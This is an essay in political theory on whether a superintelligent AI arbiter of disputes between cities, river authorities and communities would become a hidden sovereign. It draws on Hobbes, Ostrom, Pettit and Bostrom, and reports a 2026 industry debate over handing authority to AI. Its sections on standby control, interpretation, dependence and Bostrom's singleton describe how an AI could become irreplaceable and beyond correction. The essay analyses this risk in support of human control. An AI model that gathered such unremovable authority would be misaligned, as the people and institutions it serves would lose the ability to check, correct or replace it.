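# Whether a superintelligent arbiter becomes the ruler of a polycentric order

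## Polycentric order and the role proposed for a superintelligence

A polycentric political order has many centres of authority and no single ruler. Cities, water districts, courts and self-governing communities each hold limited powers of their own. Their territories and tasks often overlap, and they all act under a common set of rules. In a monocentric order, one office or body has the final power to make, enforce and change the rules. Most real governments mix the two patterns.

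Theorists have argued since the 1950s about how far up a system of authority can remain polycentric, because someone must eventually decide which authority has the right to decide what. A superintelligent AI is a new candidate for this role. It could settle disputes between authorities, enforce their agreements and interpret the rules that bind them all. An order that gave an AI this role might stay polycentric with an unusually good judge, or it might unintentionally acquire a ruler.

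### Directed and spontaneous order

The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who collected his essays on the subject in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). Polanyi opposed a movement in Britain that wanted government to steer scientific research toward practical social needs. According to Jacobs in *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951*, he based his argument on a contrast between two ways order comes about.

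In a directed order, which Polanyi called "planned" and later "corporate", a superior assigns each member a place and removes the freedom to leave it, as with soldiers on parade. In a spontaneous order, the members adjust to one another. Water settles in a jug without anything placing each drop, because gravity and the walls act on all the particles alike and the particles adjust to one another. Polanyi found the same pattern in markets, science and the common law. In the common law, a judge consults earlier decisions and adds a ruling that later judges can consult, so the body of law develops without anyone designing it.

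Polanyi did not think spontaneous order was always better than central direction, which he thought worked well for small groups but failed for large ones. In 1948 he estimated that a central body has only 1/n of the administrative power needed to run a modern economy, where n is the number of productive units. By this estimate, placing 100,000 businesses under one command would cut the rate of production to 1/100,000 of its previous level. The figure is too neat to believe as a forecast, but his concern is clear. Supply and demand change daily at every plant, and one office can attend to only so many of those changes.

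The members of Polanyi's spontaneous orders act on their own initiative under laws that apply to all of them. He held that a market can work only if a legal framework protects property and enforces contracts. Jacobs observes that science, the case Polanyi cared about most, has unofficial rulers who decide on appointments, publications and funding. So a community can leave its members rather little freedom even if it has no commander.

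### The 1961 paper on metropolitan government

Ten years after Polanyi's book, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, used the word "polycentric", "for want of a better one", to describe American cities and their suburbs. Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren were political scientists, and Charles Tiebout was an economist. They criticized a diagnosis then common among reformers, that the typical metropolitan area had too many governments and not enough government, with counties, cities and special districts overlapping and duplicating each other's work. The reformers wanted to merge them under one dominant centre, which Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren called by a borrowed nickname, "Gargantua".

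They replied that no single size of government suits every public service. Pasadena could not control its smog because the bad air covered much of southern California, so the task passed to county air pollution districts and increasingly to the state. Planning a local playground, on the other hand, hardly needs an electorate of three million. A city that discharges its sewage downstream of its own boundary affects people who have no voice in the decision. A small government also need not produce every service it provides. After Lakewood incorporated in 1954, new cities in Los Angeles County bought services from the county under contract, including police protection priced by the patrol car.

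Later fieldwork supported them. Aligica and Tarko (2012), in *Polycentricity*, describe studies of policing by Vincent Ostrom, his wife Elinor and their team. The team began in Indianapolis, where they compared small independent departments with the big-city department that served very similar neighbourhoods next door. Areas with a mixture of small, medium and large departments generally did better than cities with only one or two large ones. This is good evidence against the view that overlap is waste, but it has little bearing on who should settle a dispute between two police departments, since all of them already worked under the same state and federal courts.

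Ostrom and two colleagues left room for a centre in their definition of "polycentric", which McGinnis (2015) quotes in full in *Recognizing Varieties of Polycentric Governance*. The term means having many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of each other. Whether those centres form a working system is an empirical question. They do so to the extent that they take each other into account when competing, make contracts, or "have recourse to central mechanisms to resolve conflicts". Ostrom and colleagues also conceded in a note that competition and collaboration between governments can do harm, and may then require some central decision-making for the whole area. At least on the original wording, an order can have a shared arbiter and still count as polycentric.

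### The rules that hold the units together

Some scholars dismissed the 1961 paper as a market analogy, others as a defence of the status quo. Ostrom rejected both descriptions but thought the criticism had exposed real weaknesses, which he tried to repair in *Polycentricity* (Ostrom 1972). He started from the observation that laws do not make, apply or enforce themselves. Some people must be able to use sanctions against others, so every political system distributes decision-making power unequally. In a monocentric system, a single office or decision structure has the power to determine, enforce and alter legal relationships, and holds an ultimate monopoly over legitimate coercion. In a polycentric system, many officials and bodies hold limited and relatively autonomous shares of that power, and none has the ultimate monopoly of force. Ostrom allowed that a system of either type can contain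 elements of the other.

Polanyi's independent elements adjust to each other within a general system of rules, and Ostrom admitted that he and his co-authors had "seriously neglected" those rules. He explained that they had equated politics with government, and the business of government with supplying public services, so they had overlooked the question of who makes rules for the governments themselves and who enforces them.

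Consolidation removes that question because it leaves only one government in the region and replaces law between governments with commands from superior to subordinate. A region that keeps its many governments still needs rules that bind the city and the water district as well as the citizen, and somebody to apply them.

The dispute over a superintelligent arbiter is about who maintains those rules. If the units share power over the rules as they do over water and police, the order is polycentric at every level. If one body maintains the rules for everybody else, the units may be independent only as long as that body allows it. Ostrom read Polanyi as accepting such a body, with a polycentric economy and judiciary resting on an oligarchy that exercises the ultimate authority of government. Ostrom's own solution, taken from Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, was a constitution that many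 separate bodies enforce against one another.

Later definitions leave the same gap. Aligica and Tarko write of decision centres under an overarching set of rules, and McGinnis prefers a looser "shared repertoire" of laws, norms and understandings, but none of them specifies who has charge of the rules. Coyne comes closer in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a symposium on polycentric systems. He writes that a monocentric order relies on centralised mechanisms to resolve conflict, while a polycentric one has noncentral mechanisms. Read strictly, this would make an order with one indispensable arbiter monocentric, or nearly so, whereas the 1961 wording would not.

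### What the arbiter would do

Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) uses "superintelligence" in its plain sense of AI that can outperform all humans. An arbiter over governments would have to meet a somewhat higher standard and far exceed both people and human institutions at almost every intellectual task, including governing. The standard includes institutions because a well-staffed court already knows more than any one of its judges.

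Ostrom wrote in 1972 that a directed order runs into serious limits unless an "Omniscient Observer" exercises ultimate authority and all subordinates obey perfectly. Human directors become overloaded, and subordinates bias their reports to please them. A superintelligence would not be omniscient, but it would come far closer than any ministry has, and Polanyi's argument from the ratio of 1 to n would be much weaker. An arbiter would also do less than a central planner. The city would still run its waterworks, and the arbiter would handle only relations between the city and other units. Someone could therefore accept all of Polanyi's and Ostrom's objections to central direction and still favour the arbiter.

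The job has three functions, and it is easy to run them together:

- **Settling conflicts of jurisdiction.** Two units claim the same decision, and the arbiter rules which of them may take it.
- **Enforcing agreements between units.** A unit breaks an agreement with its neighbours, and the arbiter makes it comply or pay.
- **Interpreting the meta-rules.** These are the rules about who may decide what, and about how to make and change all the other rules. The arbiter decides what they mean when the units disagree.

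Human institutions usually divide this work. A court may rule on jurisdiction but depend on other officials to carry out the ruling. An arbiter with all three functions would meet part of Ostrom's definition of a monocentric system, because it would determine and enforce legal relationships between the units. It would have no formal power to alter the rules. People disagree about whether it could in effect alter them through interpretation, and whether it could enforce anything without the units' help.

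### A dispute over water

Suppose a city runs short of drinking water in a drought. Its council orders an emergency diversion from a river. The river-basin authority, which is responsible for the whole river, forbids the diversion. A religious community with members both in the city and elsewhere in the basin separately objects that the diversion would destroy a protected site. All three are units of the same polycentric order, and none is subordinate to another. Water is a natural test of the concept, and Ostrom and colleagues named regional water administration as another field for it.

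Under the constitution's meta-rule for such cases, a decision belongs to the smallest unit able to handle it. Each party can appeal to this rule in good faith. The council argues that the emergency is inside the city and that the city can deal with it. The basin authority answers that a city cannot "handle" a decision whose costs fall on people outside its boundaries. The religious community thinks the decision is about the site, over which no smaller body has any competence. Its case is the hardest to place because the community is defined by its members rather than by territory.

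Here the arbiter would need all three functions within a few days. It would have to rule on which unit decides, which would require defining "able to handle it." If the city had earlier signed an agreement to leave a minimum flow in the river, the arbiter would also have to enforce the agreement or excuse the city because of the drought. The parties cannot simply wait and appeal, because a mistaken refusal leaves people without water and a mistaken permission destroys a site that no later ruling can restore.

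### The quarrel of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies began to argue in public about whether people should ever hand such important decisions to superintelligent systems. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agree among themselves that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority over to such systems. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that it is hard to defend insisting on a human driver once statistics show that the machine is safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company trains Claude not to undermine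 human oversight.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that the story had blurred the distinction between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its reporting. Amodei said that more autonomy for AI would often be desirable and save lives in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

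An arbiter is hard to place on either side of Amodei's line. Deciding the water case looks like a task, because the arbiter takes in evidence and issues a ruling. But the ruling settles which government may act, which is probably governing in any ordinary sense of the word.

Others doubt that anyone will stop AI from taking control. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI said that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governing bodies, because people think it inevitable, not because they think it good. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, favours limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was unconvinced. In *Being Against Handoverism*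 (2026), he wrote that the only plan he knew of that avoids a handover without being at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI at all.

### Two opposed answers

Most of the debate treats people and machines as opposing sides. A superintelligent arbiter among many human governments falls between them, and there are two opposed views of what it would become. The first is that every political order needs a final judge, and whoever holds that position rules. A city or a basin authority would then keep its name and offices but govern only with the arbiter's permission, whatever the constitution called the arbiter.

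The second answer is that judging is one limited power among others. An arbiter can decide the water case so that no other body may reopen it, without having final authority over everything, as long as other bodies can limit or replace the arbiter. Ostrom believed this of human judges and human constitutions. In 1972 he had no reason to ask whether it would hold for a judge far abler than everyone meant to keep it in check.

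## What would make an arbiter an apex

A body has the last word on a question when nobody may reopen its ruling, and a polycentric order can contain many such bodies. An apex is a person, body or system whose decisions bind every unit and which no unit or combination of units can overrule, limit or replace. A hidden apex is an apex that the constitution does not name as one. The units need some way to tell an apex from a body that merely has the last word on a question, preferably before they appoint the arbiter.

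### The classical marks of sovereignty

The older word for something like an apex is "sovereign". The French jurist Jean Bodin gave it its modern sense in 1576, during his country's wars of religion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin*, he was answering writers who placed the Estates General above the prince, which he thought led obedient subjects to revolt. The encyclopedia article *Sovereignty, Theory of* summarizes his conception as a supreme, perpetual and indivisible power, marked by the ability to make law without anyone else's consent. A king, a group or the whole body of citizens could hold this power, but a commonwealth in which nobody held it was not properly a state.

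According to the political philosopher Philip Pettit's *Dispersing Power within the State* (2024), Bodin reasoned that laws are commands, and a command needs a commander. There can be only one commander, since two might issue contradictory laws. Because the commander is the source of the laws, they cannot bind him, and no other power within the state can stand over him. The sovereign is therefore supreme, unlimited and indivisible. Thomas Hobbes adopted all three marks in the following century. He thought that dividing a commonwealth's power would dissolve the commonwealth, and he added that whoever could judge the sovereign would be the real sovereign.

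The nineteenth-century English jurist John Austin defined the sovereign as the person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that does not habitually obey anyone else. Pettit considers this a crude "gunman" theory, and thinks that people must accept a sovereign's claims more or less willingly, not only from fear of retaliation. Austin's definition usefully relies on observable habits rather than titles. Its weakness here is that a record of obedience does not show whether the people who obeyed could have refused.

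The classical marks of sovereignty fit an arbiter poorly. It would have no formal power to make law, which Bodin considered the most important mark, and its three functions fall well short of unlimited power. The definition of an apex drops both requirements and keeps the idea that nobody else can hold the body to its limits. If no one can stop an arbiter from exceeding its narrow task, the task stays narrow only because the arbiter chooses to keep it that way.

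On indivisibility, Pettit accepts that every state needs a single bearer of ultimate authority, but he denies that the bearer must be one of the state's parts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees all the colleges and then asks to see the University. The University is what the colleges make up when they work together under common rules. Pettit argues that a polycentric state can likewise be sovereign as a whole even though no court, legislature or electorate within it is.

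If Pettit is right, the existence of a sovereign does not prove that there is an apex. But his argument relies on common rules that constrain the parts so that together they produce a coherent body of law. Under the proposal for a superintelligent arbiter, a single system would interpret those same rules. Pettit has shown that an order without an apex is conceivable, but not whether an order with such an interpreter would lack one.

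### The singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a broader concept, the "singleton", in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody else could threaten or thwart.

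A singleton can contain a huge variety of independent agents who pursue their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom suggests that a machine singleton might be virtually undetectable in its inhabitants' everyday dealings and act only as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as basic security. He also warns against assuming that it would share the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as micromanaging and expanding their own powers.

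A world could therefore have thousands of cities, river authorities and religious communities, all managing their own affairs and seldom hearing from anyone above them, and still be a singleton. Neither the number of units nor the rarity of the arbiter's interventions is good evidence that an order is polycentric. An arbiter that decides where a city's powers end and a river authority's begin is already doing something close to allocating territory.

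Bostrom's concept of a singleton does not quite match the definition of an apex. He would count a world in which all advanced cultures had converged on the same basic values, or in which one self-enforcing moral code had spread to everybody. Neither case involves a body that the units might want to overrule. But he would not count a world government on Earth if independent space colonies were within reach, whereas an arbiter could be the apex of a single river basin even with many outside powers nearby.

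The part of Bostrom's definition of a singleton that applies here is the power to prevent threats to one's own supremacy. Bostrom thinks that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever. He sees a large advantage in this, because a singleton could solve coordination problems such as arms races. He sees an equally large danger, because if it went bad, no other part of civilization would be left to overtake it.

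### Power held but not used

In an order that looks polycentric, an apex can escape notice in three ways. It may hold power it does not use. It may issue commands in the form of interpretations. Or the units may depend on it so heavily that they can no longer act on their formal rights.

Pettit (2024) argues in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that one agent dominates another by having an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in the other's choices, even if it never uses that capacity. Interfering means removing an option, penalizing it or misrepresenting it. Suppose that all the doors in front of you are open, but a doorkeeper may shut any of them at will. You can walk through whichever door you like, but only because the doorkeeper lets you. Pettit calls the doorkeeper's power standby control. The slave of a kindly Roman master lived under such control, as does an employee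 whose indulgent boss may dismiss staff for any reason.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, adds that people can be dominated without knowing it, and may find out only after the domination has ended. The dominating party must know about its power, since nobody can decide to use a power they are unaware of having. A superintelligent arbiter would very likely know its own powers.

Imagine that the arbiter is able to close the city's water intake at any time but has left the city alone for twenty years. On Pettit's account the city has drawn its water by permission throughout. (Strictly, his concern is with individual people, and he is happy to assume that the domination of a collective matters only through its effect on its members. The complaint would belong to the city's residents.)

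An arbiter designed never to want to interfere improperly would give the units a very good reason to expect decent treatment. By Pettit's standard, however, it would still be a master, though a kindly one, unless somebody else could check what it wants and correct it. Pettit thinks people escape domination by a powerful state when they share control over it. They can demand that officials give reasons, contest decisions in the courts, the media or the streets, and have some say in who holds office. Officials who know the public could use these controls will often restrain themselves in advance. So the units' ability to replace the arbiter matters as much as the arbiter's ability to shut off the water, even if neither is ever used.

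The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that any public body strong enough to check the state would itself dominate everyone. Pettit answers by distinguishing a corporate body, which can form plans for any purpose, from a team, which can only carry out plans laid down in advance. Citizens who vote in an election or challenge a law are a team. This distinction helps clarify the phrase "combination of units" in the definition of an apex. If two-thirds of the units can vote to replace the arbiter but can do little else together, they limit it without becoming a new apex. But if they can meet whenever they like and command whatever they like, Kolodny's objection seems right to me about them, and they have become the new ruler.

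Political scientists have studied a milder version of standby control, which they call the "shadow of hierarchy". Two parties bargain differently when a superior could step in. Building on the work of the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, Börzel (2007) writes in *European Governance* that the dominant structure sets or changes the rules for the subordinate structure, and entitles some actors to intervene and correct or replace the subordinate structure's results. Legislators often have this kind of influence over industry. They threaten adverse legislation unless firms change their behaviour, and the firms' response depends on how likely they think the legislators are to act (Héritier and Lehmkuhl 2008, *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*).

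Héritier and Sandra Eckert studied two European industries in this position. Plastics producers began to regulate themselves under a threat of legislation, and paper producers under a threat of stricter legislation. Two departments of the European Commission disagreed about whether legislation was desirable, which made the threat less credible, and nobody strictly monitored what the industries did next. Héritier and Lehmkuhl report that self-regulation was ineffective in plastics, while in paper strong market incentives made up for the lack of control. The threat led both industries to start regulating themselves, but without strict monitoring it did not guarantee results.

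A superintelligent arbiter would presumably watch the parties more closely than a human one. The city and the basin authority might settle the night before a hearing because each had worked out how the arbiter would rule, and they might accept terms that neither would have accepted without an arbiter. A count of rulings would miss this influence, and the more predictable the arbiter, the more of its influence would take this form. But influence through anticipated decisions is not enough to make an arbiter an apex. Companies often adjust to laws they expect a legislature to pass, yet voters can still remove the legislators.

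### Interpretation and dependence

An arbiter can also govern by interpreting the rules. Suppose it holds that a unit is "able to handle" a decision only if none of the costs fall outside its borders. Most of the city's decisions about water would then pass to the basin authority, even though nobody had amended the rules and the arbiter had cited the constitution throughout its ruling.

Official guidance can have a similar effect. In competition policy, the European Commission is formally the agent of the member states. It adopted guidelines, codes of conduct and other instruments that were not legally binding, so a search for binding orders alone would miss them. Héritier and Lehmkuhl describe these instruments as a way for the Commission to get around its political principals, with support from rulings of the European Court of Justice.

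Dependence is harder to detect because it can develop without the arbiter doing anything wrong. Suppose the constitution lets two-thirds of the units replace the arbiter, but for thirty years it has done all the hydrology and all the legal work on jurisdiction. The units still have the legal right to replace it, but they can't use that right in practice because no city now employs anyone who could take over the work or judge a successor.

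Principal-agent theory, the study of how people who delegate a task control those who perform it, gives two reasons to expect that an arbiter would be hard to control. Héritier and Lehmkuhl hypothesize from it that principals have less control over an agent in more technically complex fields. They also expect that an agent can more easily alter the terms of its contract when it serves several principals with different preferences. The European cases confirmed that conflict among principals weakens their control. An arbiter over many units would meet both conditions, since the units would not understand its work and would need an arbiter because they disagree. The European evidence concerns human agencies and industries, so it can suggest the direction of the effect but not its size.

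### Five tests

Since titles and visible activity are both unreliable, a test for an apex has to concern what the arbiter and the units are able to do. The definition leads to five questions:

1. Overruling: can anyone else set aside its decisions?
2. Jurisdiction: who fixes which disputes it may decide? (Lawyers call the power to decide this for oneself competence-competence.)
3. Execution: does it need others to carry out its rulings?
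4. Replacement: can the units remove it and appoint another?
5. Meta-rules: can it change the rules about who may decide what?

Each question has a legal answer and a practical one, and where they differ, the practical one should count. A right does not protect the units much if they would lose their water supply by exercising it.

| | Football referee | Arbitrator chosen by the parties | Constitutional monarch | Arbiter in the water case |
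|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overruling | Rarely possible | A court can, on narrow grounds | Ministers and parliament can, in practice | No appeal on the diversion itself |
| Jurisdiction | The laws of the game | The parties' agreement, which courts can review | Constitution and custom | Unsettled; perhaps the arbiter |
| Execution | Needs players and league | Needs the parties or a court | Needs ministers and officials | Depends on who works the sluice gates |
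| Replacement | Easy, for the next match | Possible by agreement | Possible but difficult | Depends on whether the units could manage without it |
| Meta-rules | Cannot change them | Cannot change them | Cannot change them alone | No formal power; perhaps through interpretation |

The referee's decision on whether there was a goal is final, and the league does not change the score if a newspaper later prints a photograph contradicting it. But other people write the laws of the game, and the league appoints a referee for each match. If a player refuses to leave the field after a red card, the referee can do little more than abandon the match and report the player.

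An arbitrator in a contract dispute is in a similar position. The parties' agreement creates the job and sets its limits, and a winner whose opponent will not pay has to ask a court to enforce the award. Both examples are a little too comforting, because stronger institutions back the referee and the arbitrator. A superintelligent arbiter at the top of a polycentric order would have only the units to back it.

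A constitutional monarch is the opposite of a hidden apex, with much less power in practice than on paper. In 1990 King Baudouin of Belgium refused to sign a law permitting abortion. The government declared him unable to reign, the ministers signed the law themselves, and parliament restored him to his functions within two days. The need for his signature had seemed to give him a veto, but the other institutions enacted the law without it. A doorkeeper who could be bypassed like this would not dominate anyone very much.

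Whether the arbiter in the water case is an apex depends on details the case leaves open. In one version, engineers employed by the basin authority work the sluice gates, local courts refuse to apply rulings outside the arbiter's jurisdiction, and the units keep enough hydrologists and lawyers to appoint a successor. This arbiter makes the final decision on the diversion but is not an apex, however intelligent it is. In another version, the arbiter works the gates, decides which disputes it may hear, and has run the basin for so long that nobody could take over. This arbiter is an apex, even if the constitution is worded the same in both versions.

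What probably matters most is whether the units can replace the arbiter and whether they can refuse to carry out its rulings. If they can replace it next month, they still control it, even if nobody may overrule it and it interprets its own powers broadly. If it also needs their staff to carry out its rulings, they can resist in the meantime, provided the staff are able to refuse. If the units can do neither, a right of appeal does little to limit the arbiter, because it could ignore the result.

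### A threshold or a scale

Bodin would have found the idea of a partial sovereign confused, since a power that someone else can limit is not supreme. The definition of an apex is also all-or-nothing, because an arbiter is an apex only if no combination of units can overrule, limit or replace it. There is also a practical argument for this view. Once the units cannot replace an arbiter, it can weaken the remaining checks, which then last only as long as it tolerates them. A small loss of control near that point could matter far more than a large loss earlier.

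The case for degrees starts from Pettit's observation that domination varies in at least five respects. An agent may find intrusion more or less agreeable, and its power may come from a lucky opportunity or a lasting advantage. It may use the power or leave it unused. It may be able to remove an option or only to penalize it, and it may face many obstacles or few. For an arbiter, the obstacles are the most useful thing to measure. An arbiter that needs the consent of ten engineers to close a gate has less power than one that needs the consent of two.

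The European Union is an example of power that varies in this way. Its Court of Justice can rule authoritatively against a member state, but, as Börzel points out, the Union has no force to make the state comply, and national courts and officials have to carry out the ruling. The member states can limit the Union's institutions by rewriting the treaties, but only if they all agree. Börzel thought in 2007 that this threat had become much weaker because it now required the consent of 27 governments. The six founding members had the same right and could use it far more easily. Picking one later member whose arrival made the difference would be arbitrary.

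Pettit combines the two views when he writes about persons. Domination comes in degrees, but he also sets a threshold: a person counts as free if they have enough protection to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A similar approach seems right for an arbiter. The five tests roughly measure how close it is to being an apex, and it crosses a real threshold when the units could no longer recover control by their own efforts.

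That threshold is hard to find in practice because it depends on what would happen if the units tried to replace the arbiter, and they may not try until they have a serious grievance. If nobody has used the right of replacement for thirty years, its existence is weak evidence that anyone still can. The units would learn more by replacing the arbiter from time to time when nothing was wrong.

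## The argument that every order needs a final judge

The best-known argument for a ruler with unlimited power comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes wrote it during the English civil wars, which he blamed on the belief that the King, the Lords and the Commons each held a share of power. He argued that anyone who tries to limit a ruler only creates another ruler. Philosophers call this the regress argument because it describes a series of judges, each placed over the one before. If Hobbes was right, a superintelligent arbiter must either be the ruler or be subordinate to one.

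Hobbes never set the argument out in one place, but four of his chapters supply the steps:

1. Peace requires that someone settle disputes. In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes reasons that where nobody decides controversies, people have no protection against their neighbours. They all keep the right to defend themselves by force, which is a condition of war.
2. Limits on a ruler create a new kind of dispute. Some people will claim that the ruler has broken the limits, and others will deny it. With no judge to decide between them, Hobbes writes, "it returns therefore to the sword again".
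3. The ruler cannot be the judge of those limits. Someone who can cancel an obligation at will is not under one, as Hobbes argues in chapter 26, *Of Civil Laws*.
4. Anyone else who can hold the ruler to the limits has more power than the ruler. In chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, Hobbes concludes that people who want to reduce a sovereign's power must submit to a greater power.
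5. This judge is either unlimited or has limits of its own, which need another judge. In chapter 29, *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes writes that setting a judge over the sovereign makes a second sovereign, then a third to punish the second, "and so continually without end".
6. An endless series of judges never settles anything. So either the order falls apart, or the series stops at someone whom nobody may judge.

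The philosopher Jean Hampton reconstructed Hobbes's case in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (2012) summarizes her reading of Hobbes as requiring people to give up all their rights to a sovereign, who may then rule as she sees fit. Their relationship to the sovereign resembles that of a slave to a master.

Some of Hobbes's other arguments against limited rulers are poor. For instance, he claims that a ruler cannot make a covenant with the people as a whole, because they are not yet one person. In course notes for Pomona College, the philosopher Michael Green asks why the people could not appoint a representative who is not a sovereign. Green thinks Hobbes's best argument is the claim in the second step that ruler and subjects have no common judge.

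### A final judge for each dispute

Part of the regress argument is valid. Suppose an order has a finite number of authorities, and one authority is greater than another if it can hold the other to its limits. If these rankings never form a circle, at least one authority has nobody above it. But there may be several such authorities, just as a village may have several heads of family, and Hobbes's argument requires exactly one.

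The gap is easier to see in logical notation. Let F(j, d) mean that judge j's decision on dispute d is final. Hobbes's first step, at most, supports this statement:

∀d ∃j F(j, d): for every dispute, there is some judge whose decision is final.

His conclusion is a different one:

∃j ∀d F(j, d): there is some judge whose decision is final for every dispute.

Take three quieter disputes from the river basin of the water example, and give each its own judge.

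| Dispute | River tribunal | City court | Religious council |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much water must stay in the river | Final | – | – |
| How the city rations its supply among households | – | Final | – |
| Who may lead worship at the protected site | – | – | Final |

Every dispute has a final judge, but no single judge has the final say in all of them. The political theorist M. M. Goldsmith asked in a 1980 article whether Hobbes's theory of sovereignty contains a fallacy. An obvious candidate is the inference that because each dispute has a final judge, one judge must have the final say in all disputes.

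The slide was common long after Hobbes. Morris (2000), in *The Very Idea of Popular Sovereignty*, quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought that an absolute power "must in all governments reside somewhere", and placed it in Parliament. The historian Gordon Wood, whom Morris also quotes, found that by the early 1770s many American colonists felt unable to contest the doctrine, although it seriously weakened their own case. Morris separates three ideas that the doctrine treats as one. An authority is final if nobody can appeal beyond it, highest if it stands at the top of a chain of command, and supreme if it can regulate every other authority in the realm. The river tribunal is final on river levels without being highest or supreme.

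Hobbes's answer is that the powers of government depend on each other. A ruler who gives away the army keeps the courts "in vain", because nobody will carry out the judgments, and an army is no use to a ruler who cannot raise money. On this view, three separate judges are final in name only, and the real final judge is whoever commands the force behind all three. *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* agrees that the power to enforce must follow the authority to decide, but argues that a complex system such as that of the United States may escape Hobbes's dilemma if determinate rules govern it. In the river basin, this would mean that each judge has officers who carry out only that judge's decisions. This seems workable as long as the judges agree about who decides what.

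### The quarrel over which judge decides

Hobbes's best answer is that separate judges will not agree about that. In chapter 29 he describes a country where a civil power declares what is law and a "ghostly", or spiritual, power declares what is sin. Hobbes holds that sin is nothing other than breaking the law, so a church that may decide what is sin also claims to decide what is law. Each subject then has two masters who both expect obedience. Hobbes expected civil war, because he thought both powers would always have supporters. The civil power would have many, since its authority is visible and reasonable, and the church would have enough to cause trouble, since people fear ghosts more than other things.

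The emergency diversion creates the same difficulty. The river tribunal treats it as a question of river levels, the city court as a question of the city's supply, and the religious council as a question about the site. Each has the final say in its own field, and each can describe the diversion so that it falls within that field. A dispute over which description counts also needs a final judge. If the three judges disagree about who that is, that disagreement needs a judge as well, and the regress starts again.

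The first of the three functions proposed for the superintelligence is settling conflicts of jurisdiction, so the objection that different disputes can have different judges is weaker here than elsewhere. A polycentric order can divide ordinary disputes among many judges, but the proposal gives every dispute about who decides to a single judge. For disputes about jurisdiction, the claim that "one judge is final for every dispute" is therefore true by design rather than a fallacy.

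Still, an arbiter that only assigns cases does not decide everything, because it can choose only among results that other judges are willing to reach. Suppose the city court would permit the diversion, while the river tribunal and the religious council would forbid it. The arbiter then chooses the outcome by assigning the case, without ruling on the drought. But if all three would forbid the diversion, the arbiter cannot get the water released by assigning the case to any of them. The arbiter comes much closer to Hobbes's sovereign if it may keep cases for itself, and closer still if it also enforces the rulings and interprets the rules.

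On Hobbes's account, the arbiter's intelligence would not give it any authority either. He rejected the judge Edward Coke's view that law is a kind of reason that lawyers perfect through long study. Hobbes replied that long study can confirm mistakes, and that people who have studied equally hard still disagree. On his view, an assembly would not acquire the power to make law however many wise men it contained. Yooin Song argues similarly in *The Many Kings Problem*, a self-published 2026 essay, that a world's many superhuman AI systems could carry out any rule superbly and still be unable to settle who has the final say about the rules, because that question depends on commitments that no amount of computation can supply. If each of the basin's judges had a superintelligent adviser, the judges might only get better at arguing that the case was theirs to decide.

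Instead of using an arbiter, the units could have the three judges vote on jurisdiction. Song points to a difficulty that Pettit and the philosopher Christian List have studied. Suppose the city may decide only if it is competent to manage the emergency and the costs fall mostly inside its borders. The judges vote as follows.

| Judge | Is the city competent? | Do the costs fall mostly inside? | May the city decide? |
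|---|---|---|---|
| City court | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| River tribunal | Yes | No | No |
| Religious council | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure avoids every such contradiction while meeting a few reasonable-looking requirements, such as counting all judges equally and treating all questions alike. Hobbes would have seen this as support for his view that contradictions in the law could not easily arise where one person, the sovereign, spoke for the commonwealth.

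Song takes the theorem to rule out any constitutional settlement that respects every agent's judgment, which is too strong in practice. The three judges could agree to vote only on the two conditions, which would let the city decide, or only on the result, which would not. Either method works, but the choice between them determines the outcome, so the judges must agree on one before the drought.

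### Disputes that nobody settles

Hobbes assumed that every serious dispute must have a judge. John Locke denied this in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Locke thought that if a ruler and a people disagree about whether the ruler has betrayed their trust, there may be no judge on earth who can decide between them. The people can then only "appeal to heaven", meaning they resist by force and leave the judgment to God. So Locke agreed with Hobbes that a limited ruler and the people may have no common judge, but he did not conclude that the ruler's power must be unlimited.

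Hobbes saw an appeal to heaven as a return to the sword. Green develops the worry in Pomona College's *Sovereignty Notes for March 2*. If a right of revolution obliges the government to give way, any armed crowd can dissolve the state, but if the government may lawfully resist, it is hard to see what the right is for. One possible reply is that the right matters mainly before anyone uses it, because a ruler who expects resistance has a reason to stay within the limits.

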